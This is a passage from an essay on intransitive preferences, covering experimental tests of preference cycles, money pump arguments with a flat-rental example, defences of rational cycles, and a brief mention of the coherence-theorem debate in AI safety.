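A good fit to the mixture model does not fully restore the utility function that May attacked. The adviser's ranking changes because she is in a different building, but a student choosing between the same two gambles for the tenth time has no such obvious reason to change. If the student's ranking still shifts, a utility function may describe each answer, but no single function describes all of them.

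The psychologist Michael Birnbaum separates errors from changes of preference by asking the same question twice within a short time. If the true preference stays the same, the two answers differ only when exactly one is an error. With an error rate of e, the probability of this is 2e(1 − e), so if 32 percent of people give different answers, the error rate is 20 percent. Each question can have its own error rate, so this method could have tested whether May's students found x and z unusually hard to compare. Birnbaum has used such models to argue that Butler and Pogrebna's cycles could result from errors combined with transitive preferences that change.

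### Mate choice and response times

*Transitive mate preferences* (Wang, He and He, 2021), the experiment closest to May's in subject matter, found cycles in few individuals. Participants chose repeatedly between pairs of potential partners, for both short-term and long-term relationships. All four transitive models of their choices did better than the four models that allow cycles. The best was strong stochastic transitivity, which requires P(xz) to be at least as large as the larger of P(xy) and P(yz) when both are at least one half. These results make it unlikely that a quarter of people have cyclic preferences among partners in general, but they don't show whether May's three partners, whom he had designed to produce a cycle, would do so reliably.

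Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Garagnani (2024), in *Identifying Nontransitive Preferences*, look for cycles that noise cannot explain by using the time people take to choose. People tend to answer faster when their preference is stronger, and to make more errors when it is weak. Errors should therefore be slow. Suppose someone chooses x over y 60 percent of the time. If the choices of y were the quick ones, the person might really prefer y. But if x is ahead among the answers within one second, within two seconds, and at every other time limit, the real preference must be for x. In symbols, the condition is

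P(xy)F(xy)(t) ≥ P(yx)F(yx)(t) for every time t,

where F(xy)(t) is the share of the choices of x that the person made within time t.

They applied this to two earlier lottery experiments, with 60 and 30 participants. One participant in the second experiment chose a 41 percent chance of $400 over a 38 percent chance of $425 in 65 percent of trials, and chose the $425 lottery over a 35 percent chance of $450 in 90 percent. The same person chose the $450 lottery over the $400 one in 60 percent of trials. All three preferences met the condition, so the response times revealed a cycle. Another participant's choices seemed to form a similar cycle, with majorities of 55, 80 and 60 percent, but the last preference failed the test. The mixture model's inequality separates the two people in the same way, with sums of 1.15 and 0.95, although with only 20 answers per pair, the difference could be due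 to chance.

The response times were often inconclusive. Where they revealed every preference around a loop of lotteries, the preferences formed a cycle in an average of 19 percent of each participant's loops in the first experiment and 14 percent in the second. Individual figures ranged from zero to 50 percent. The stricter test confirmed 19 percent of the apparent cycles that earlier researchers would have counted as violations of weak stochastic transitivity in the first experiment, and 40 percent in the second. The rest could be noise or real cycles.

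In the most frequent cycles, people repeatedly gave up a little prize money for a slightly better chance of winning, then gave up much of that chance to get the money back. Tversky's subjects had cycled in the opposite direction, choosing the higher prize when two gambles were similar and the better chance when they were far apart. Both patterns fit his idea that people treat small differences differently from large ones.

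Alós-Ferrer and colleagues conclude that no model of transitive preferences with noise can explain the cycles that pass their test. Their proof allows for noise of almost any shape, but it assumes that the noise averages out to zero and that people answer faster when their preference is stronger. The second assumption could fail for someone who sometimes glances at the prizes and answers at once, and at other times works through the probabilities, because the quick answers would then come from a quick method rather than a strong preference. Still, these results are harder to dismiss than May's because they come from many repeated choices and use evidence that he did not have.

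The most recent experiments suggest that the layout of the information affects how often people violate transitivity. *Within-alternative processing supports transitivity of preferences in multiattribute choice* (2026) reports three experiments that found violations even with the statistical method that Regenwetter and colleagues recommend, but far fewer when the display helped people judge each option as a whole. A related abstract, *Violations of choice transitivity depend on “within-attribute” vs. “within-alternative” processes*, reports that student participants violated transitivity more often when the display grouped information by attribute than when it grouped it by option. May described one partner at a time, which should have made cycles less likely. A version that set the two partners' intelligence side by side, then their looks, then their wealth, might have produced more than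 17 cycles.

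## Is a preference cycle irrational? Money pumps and coherence arguments

If some of May's 17 students had settled cyclic preferences, that would refute a theory of how people choose, but it would not show how they ought to choose. Nobody revises arithmetic because people make mistakes in it. May blurred this distinction when he wrote that "rational individuals" exhibit circularities, since his experiment did not test whether the students were rational.

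Many theorists have thought cycles are a mistake. Bar-Hillel and Margalit quote R. Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa, who wrote in 1957 that someone who becomes aware of intransitive answers "is willing to admit inconsistency" and to change them. But this willingness could merely reflect respect for a familiar rule. A coherence argument is meant to give a stronger reason by showing that an agent who breaks some condition on preferences, such as transitivity, is open to a sure loss or to an outcome worse than another they could have had. The best-known example is the money pump.

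### The money pump

A money pump is a series of trades, each accepted because of the agent's own preferences, that leaves the agent with a sure loss. Marriage partners fit the story badly. Nobody owns a partner or can exchange one for a fee, and someone who leaves x for z may find that x won't have them back. Flats are easier to trade. Edward, in *Transitivity of preferences and well-known counterexamples*, retells an example by the philosopher Johanna Thoma, who is choosing among three affordable flats. With the labels changed to match May's cycle, they are:

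| Flat | Size | View | Commute |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | 40 m² | garden | 5 minutes |
| y | 100 m² | brick wall | 30 minutes |
| z | 70 m² | skyline, lake and woods | 60 minutes |

Thoma prefers flat x to flat y for its view and commute, y to z for its size and commute, and z to x for its size and view. Each time, the preferred flat is better on two of the three criteria, which is also how May explained his students' choices.

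Suppose a tenant with these preferences has reserved x, and the letting agent charges $50 to change a reservation. The tenant prefers z to x, so they pay $50 to switch. They then pay $50 to move from z to y, and another $50 to move from y to x. They have the flat they started with and are $150 poorer, and the agent can offer them z again. A matchmaker who charged for changing a booked introduction could take money from one of May's students in the same way.

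Davidson, McKinsey and Suppes published the first example of a money pump in *Outlines of a Formal Theory of Value, I* (1955), a year after May's paper, which they do not cite. A cynical department head offers a Mr. S. a full professorship at $5,000, an associate professorship at $5,500 or an assistant professorship at $6,000. Mr. S. prefers the higher rank when the salaries are $500 apart, but he prefers the assistant professorship to the full one because $1,000 outweighs the difference in rank. The head takes $25 to raise him from assistant to associate professor and another $25 to make him a full professor. He then remarks that Mr. S. would rather be an assistant professor, which he can arrange, "provided ...", and the story breaks off. With only two criteria, rank and salary, counting how many favor each job would give a tie on every pair. The cycle arises because Mr. S. gives two salary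 differences of $500 less combined weight than one of $1,000, much as Tversky's subjects gave too little weight to small differences in probability.

Davidson and his co-authors credited the idea to Norman Dalkey of the RAND Corporation. They used the story to argue instead that Mr. S. cannot choose rationally, because whichever job he picks, he prefers another. In *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), Gustafsson doubts that they meant to show exploitation and suggests they may have meant that Mr. S. would regret any choice. The name "money pump" dates from a 1965 work by Ward Edwards, Harold Lindman and Lawrence Phillips. Edwards had discussed May's paper in Chicago.

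### What the story assumes about the tenant

The tenant must care enough about each preference to pay for it. Gustafsson assumes that anyone who strictly prefers one option to another does so by some margin, however small. If the smallest coin is worth more than that margin, the exploiter can ask for a small chance of receiving the coin instead. The argument only needs the tenant to pay something, however little, for what they could have kept for free. But someone who is indifferent between x and z has no reason to pay for either, and May made the students choose between options, so indifference could look like preference. We therefore can't tell from his results how many of the 17 students would have paid, though offering them trades would have helped to find out.

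The tenant's preferences must also stay the same throughout. Someone who tires of a long commute may pay to move back without being irrational. A person who wavers between transitive rankings, as in the mixture model of Regenwetter and colleagues, could pay the same three fees as the tenant, so the loss alone does not prove that someone's preferences are cyclic. Davidson and colleagues wrote that they would reconsider their verdict on Mr. S. if he had changed his mind after his first two choices. Other critics have objected that the tenant can stop the losses by revising the cyclic preferences. Gustafsson replies that this concedes the argument, which is directed at the preferences the tenant had to give up.

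Finally, the tenant must ignore earlier trades. At the third offer they compare y with "x at a cost of $50". If they compared y with "x at a cost of $50, when I could have kept it for nothing", they might refuse. Gustafsson answers that if people could distinguish outcomes in any way they liked, no pattern of choices would count as a cycle. He therefore allows a distinction only where it is rational to care about it, and thinks it irrational to care about a chance that has already gone. This reply is reasonable, but it makes the argument for transitivity, which was supposed to be a purely formal condition, depend on a judgement about what people may rationally care about.

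### Agents who see the offers coming

In 1986 the philosopher Frederic Schick objected that a person who sees the pattern can refuse further offers. Gustafsson accepts this as an objection to the original story, because losing money to someone who knows more than you need not be irrational. In a fair test, the tenant has to know about all the offers in advance.

The tenant can then use backward induction, which means predicting the last choice first and reasoning back from it. Suppose the first two trades are free and the third costs $50. The tenant knows that if they held y, they would pay for x. Taking y at the second step would therefore leave them with x and $50 less. They prefer z to that, so they accept only the first trade, keep z and lose nothing.

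Wlodek Rabinowicz's *Money Pump with Foresight* (2000) answered this by having the exploiter repeat any offer that the tenant refuses, up to three offers in all. If the tenant accepts the first offer and holds z, refusing the second only means taking y at the third. They prefer x at a cost of $50 to y, so they would accept both remaining offers and end up with x. If they refuse the first offer, the two remaining offers will take them to y. The first decision is therefore between y and x at a cost of $50, and the tenant chooses to pay.

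But this reasoning requires the tenant to predict sensible choices even at points they could reach only by choosing irrationally, when they might have good reason to stop trusting themselves. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz (2020), in *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*, avoid the problem with a shorter scheme. The tenant holds x and knows that the agent will make these offers in order, stopping as soon as the tenant accepts one:

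1. Pay $50 and keep x.
2. Exchange x for y, free of charge.
3. Exchange x for z, free of charge.

At the third offer the tenant would take z, which they prefer to x. Refusing the second offer therefore means getting z, so they would accept that offer and get y, which they prefer. Refusing the first offer then means getting y. They would rather pay $50 and have x, so they pay at the first offer. They could have kept x for free by refusing all three offers. At each stage the recommended choice ends the dealings, so the tenant's reasoning never relies on how they would behave after a mistake.

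A shortsighted tenant would escape this scheme, because someone who ignores the later offers sees no reason to pay $50 to keep a flat they already have. For a tenant who looks ahead, paying makes sense as protection against their own later choices. Gustafsson agrees, but he criticizes the tenant's preferences, because only the cycle stops the tenant from keeping x for free.

In 2017, Arif Ahmed proposed another way to avoid the money pump. Under his rule, people should avoid, where they can, any option that might lead to an outcome they would not choose from the full list. Getting x for a fee is such an outcome, because x without the fee is also on the list, so the tenant refuses the first offer and ends up with y. Gustafsson objects that the tenant has then passed up something they prefer to y for the sake of an option they know they will not get.

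The other way out is resolute choice, making a plan and sticking to it. The tenant decides at the start to refuse every offer, does so, and keeps x. In *Money Pump with Foresight*, Rabinowicz grants that nobody can exploit a resolute person, but argues that rationality does not require resoluteness, because rationality may apply to actions one at a time. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson makes the stronger claim that resoluteness is no defence of the cycle. When the third offer comes, the tenant prefers z to x. If they refuse it, they act against that preference. If making the plan changed the preference, they no longer have the cycle. And if they value sticking to the plan for its own sake, Gustafsson thinks they are giving weight to a decision whose reasons no longer apply.

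Gustafsson needs this stronger claim because, if resoluteness is optional, some people with cyclic preferences never lose anything, so the cycle alone cannot cause the loss. The tenant's reasons for the plan may also still hold. They planned to refuse z because a person who would accept it ends up paying for a flat they already have, and they can still see the point of being someone who refuses. The money pump argument assumes an answer to the main question in this part of the debate, which is whether a rational choice may depend on options that are no longer available.

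### May's students with all three partners in view

Some of the 17 students might have ranked the partners x, y, z if they had seen all three together, but still chosen z over x as a pair. The scheme of three offers requires the student to know about every offer, and so to know about all three partners from the start. How the student then responds to the offers depends on what brings back the preference for z over x.

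The pump works if the preference depends on which partners are still available, because only x and z remain at the last offer, so the student would choose z, and the rest of the reasoning follows. It fails if the preference depends on which partners the student has in mind, because the student still remembers y, keeps to the ranking x, y, z, and refuses all three offers. Only a trader who hid the later offers could profit from this student, and Gustafsson does not count such losses as evidence of irrationality. For this student, the money pump is a practical reason to look at all the options before paying for any.

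### No best option, and the order of choices

The charge that someone with a preference cycle has no best option is also open to doubt. Levy argues in *Money Pumps, Diachronic and Synchronic* that preferences between pairs do not by themselves imply any pattern of preference over all three options. Without a further assumption linking the two, we cannot infer from the cycle whether the person can settle on one of the three.

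Even someone whose preferences remain cyclic when considering all three options together can still have an acceptable choice. Gustafsson describes a rule under which an option is acceptable unless another option beats both it and everything it beats. Under this rule x, y and z are all acceptable. Paying $50 to get x is not acceptable, because x without the fee beats both that option and y, the only option it beats.

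Bar-Hillel and Margalit add that other people can manipulate someone with cyclic preferences by controlling the order of choices. Suppose a student prefers x to y, y to z, and z to x. The student compares two partners, drops the loser, and compares the winner with the third. The partner left out of the first comparison always wins. If x and z come first, for example, z wins and then loses to y. A matchmaker could therefore steer the student to any of the three by arranging the order of introductions. This objection fits May's example better than the money pump does, because it doesn't require the student to pay fees or return to a former partner.

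Bar-Hillel and Margalit call such penalties "at least a nuisance", but don't think they prove that cycles are irrational. That seems right when the options are close in value, because it then matters little which one the person ends up with. It is less convincing when the person ignores how large the differences are and only counts how many criteria favor each option.

### Defences of rational cycles

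In some situations, a sensible person should have cyclic preferences. Bar-Hillel and Margalit imagine three runners who race in pairs. A beats B 55 percent of the time, B beats C 60 percent, and C beats A 65 percent. Like the broker with three portfolios, someone who bets on the likelier winner has a preference cycle and makes the better bet each time. A seller cannot use this cycle as a money pump, because when A races B, a bet on C is worthless. If the seller also offers to change the race, the bettor may pay until the race is C against A, which offers the best odds, and will then stop.

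They say the same of regret. A person might prefer gaining $800 on shares they had just bought to gaining $900 on shares they had forgotten about, and prefer that $900 to gaining $1,000 on the shares they had left after selling half the day before. They could still prefer the $1,000 to the $800, because the difference is large enough to outweigh the regret. Each outcome here includes the person's feeling about what they did or could have done.

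However, Bar-Hillel and Margalit put choices like May's in a different class, because partner x is equally intelligent, good-looking and wealthy whether the alternative is y or z. They defend cycles in these choices more modestly, arguing that a rule such as counting criteria saves effort, which may justify an occasional cycle. They even suggest that a person's underlying preferences may always be transitive, and that such rules only reverse the order of options that are nearly equal in value.

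Fishburn (1991), in *Nontransitive Preferences in Decision Theory*, reports that some theorists see cycles as "potential truths of reasoned comparisons". Fishburn's models replace the utility function, which gives each option a number, with a function φ that compares two options. φ(x, y) is positive when the person prefers x to y, and φ(y, x) = −φ(x, y). In a preference cycle, φ(x, y), φ(y, z) and φ(z, x) are all positive. This involves no contradiction because φ gives numbers only to pairs of options.

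For lotteries, the model averages φ over the possible pairs of outcomes. If all three numbers in the cycle equal 1, comparing an even lottery among x, y and z with x gives an average of (0 − 1 + 1)/3 = 0, so the person is indifferent between the lottery and x. The same holds for y and z. Since no single option is better than the lottery, a person who is willing to draw lots has a reasonable choice. But once the draw has given them x, they again prefer z. The model makes it possible to analyze cycles mathematically, but it doesn't settle whether anyone has good reason to hold cyclic preferences.

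Baumann (2022), in *Rational Intransitive Preferences*, argues that people sometimes do. Fred can have pizza for $2, spaghetti for $4 or saltimbocca, an Italian veal dish, for $6. He likes the dearer dishes more. A difference of $2 hardly matters to him, but a difference of $4 does. Baumann gives these illustrative values:

| Comparison | Advantage in taste | Advantage in money | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
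| Spaghetti over pizza | +0.3 | −0.001 | +0.299 |
| Saltimbocca over spaghetti | +0.3 | −0.001 | +0.299 |
| Pizza over saltimbocca | −0.6 | +0.799 | +0.199 |

Fred's preferences form a cycle, but Baumann concludes that a cycle can be rational if the person uses two or more criteria and at least one is non-linear, as money is for Fred. A cycle in preferences based on taste alone would still be irrational. By this standard, May's students could have been rational, because they had three criteria and a majority count treats every difference as equally large.

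Baumann replies to the money pump that a rational person would refuse the deal once they saw what was going on, and that anyone who could not foresee it was unlucky. This does not answer the scheme of three offers, in which the tenant foresees everything. Baumann also thinks that the argument begs the question, because it relies on the assumption that people can always avoid cycles, and that it would at most show that Fred is irrational in a way he cannot help.

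Yet Fred does seem able to reconsider his preferences. By Baumann's figures, $4 counts 0.799 against an option in one step but only 0.002 in two steps of $2, a difference of about 400 times. Once Fred notices this, he can ask how much $4 matters to him. Baumann would answer that options have no value apart from comparisons, and that any preference among three options must rest on preferences between pairs. Butler and Pogrebna's experiment counts against the second claim as a description of people, since the students in it often ranked three lotteries in ways that disagreed with their choices between pairs.

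### From no cycles to a utility function

Even if the money pump shows that cycles are irrational, it doesn't follow that a rational person's preferences fit a utility function. Mongin (2012), in *The Extended Money Pump Argument*, points out that the classic version covers only cycles of strict preference. Suppose someone can't taste the difference between one and two lumps of sugar in coffee, or between two and three, but prefers three lumps to one. They are indifferent in the first two comparisons, so there is no strict cycle. But no utility function that covers indifference can fit these preferences, because it would have to give one, two and three lumps the same number and also give three lumps a higher number than one.

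Gustafsson extends the argument to this case with gambles that depend on which of three events occurs:

| Gamble | First event | Second event | Third event |
|---|---|---|---|
| G | three lumps | one lump | two lumps |
| H | one lump | two lumps | three lumps |
| K | two lumps | three lumps | one lump |

Gamble G gives the person a cup they prefer to H's in the first event and one they like as much as H's in the other two. If they prefer a gamble that is better in one event and never worse, they prefer G to H. For the same reason, they prefer H to K and K to G. This is a strict cycle, so the exploiter can use the earlier scheme. The gambles are arranged like the partners in May's table, with events in place of criteria.

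A utility function in the full sense also requires completeness, which means that for every pair of options the person either prefers one or is indifferent. With a finite set of options and no cycles, it is always possible to give preferred options higher numbers. But any two numbers are either equal or one is higher, so if someone can't compare an apple with an orange, the numbers will still imply a preference or indifference that the person doesn't have.

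Incomplete preferences are harder to exploit. Suppose the person can't compare the apple with the orange, and still can't when the apple is worth a cent less. They might swap the apple for the orange, and then the orange for the apple less a cent. Neither swap goes against a preference, but they don't have to make either. Gustafsson constructs a longer series of offers in which they do have to pay, but his argument needs more assumptions than the one against cycles. It fails if rationality requires people to keep to a plan whenever they don't prefer to abandon it. Gustafsson rejects that requirement, but it is easier to accept than full resoluteness because it never requires anyone to act against a preference.

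Completeness is also central to a dispute about artificial agents. Some writers on AI safety have argued that capable agents will act as if they maximise expected utility, since otherwise they would choose strategies that are worse by their own standards than other available ones. The philosopher Elliott Thornley replied in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023) that no theorem proves this, and that agents with incomplete preferences can avoid such losses. One critic answered with a money pump for an agent that prefers A to B and B to C but cannot compare A with C. The agent might choose C over A, pay a cent to exchange C for B, and pay another to exchange B for A. But an agent that knows these offers in advance can foresee that choosing C means paying two cents to end up with A, and can choose A at the start.

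May required students to choose between the partners in each pair, which hid incomplete preferences as well as indifference. A student who preferred x to y and y to z, but could not compare x with z, would have been counted among the 17 with cyclic preferences if they chose z over x, and among the other 45 if they chose x.
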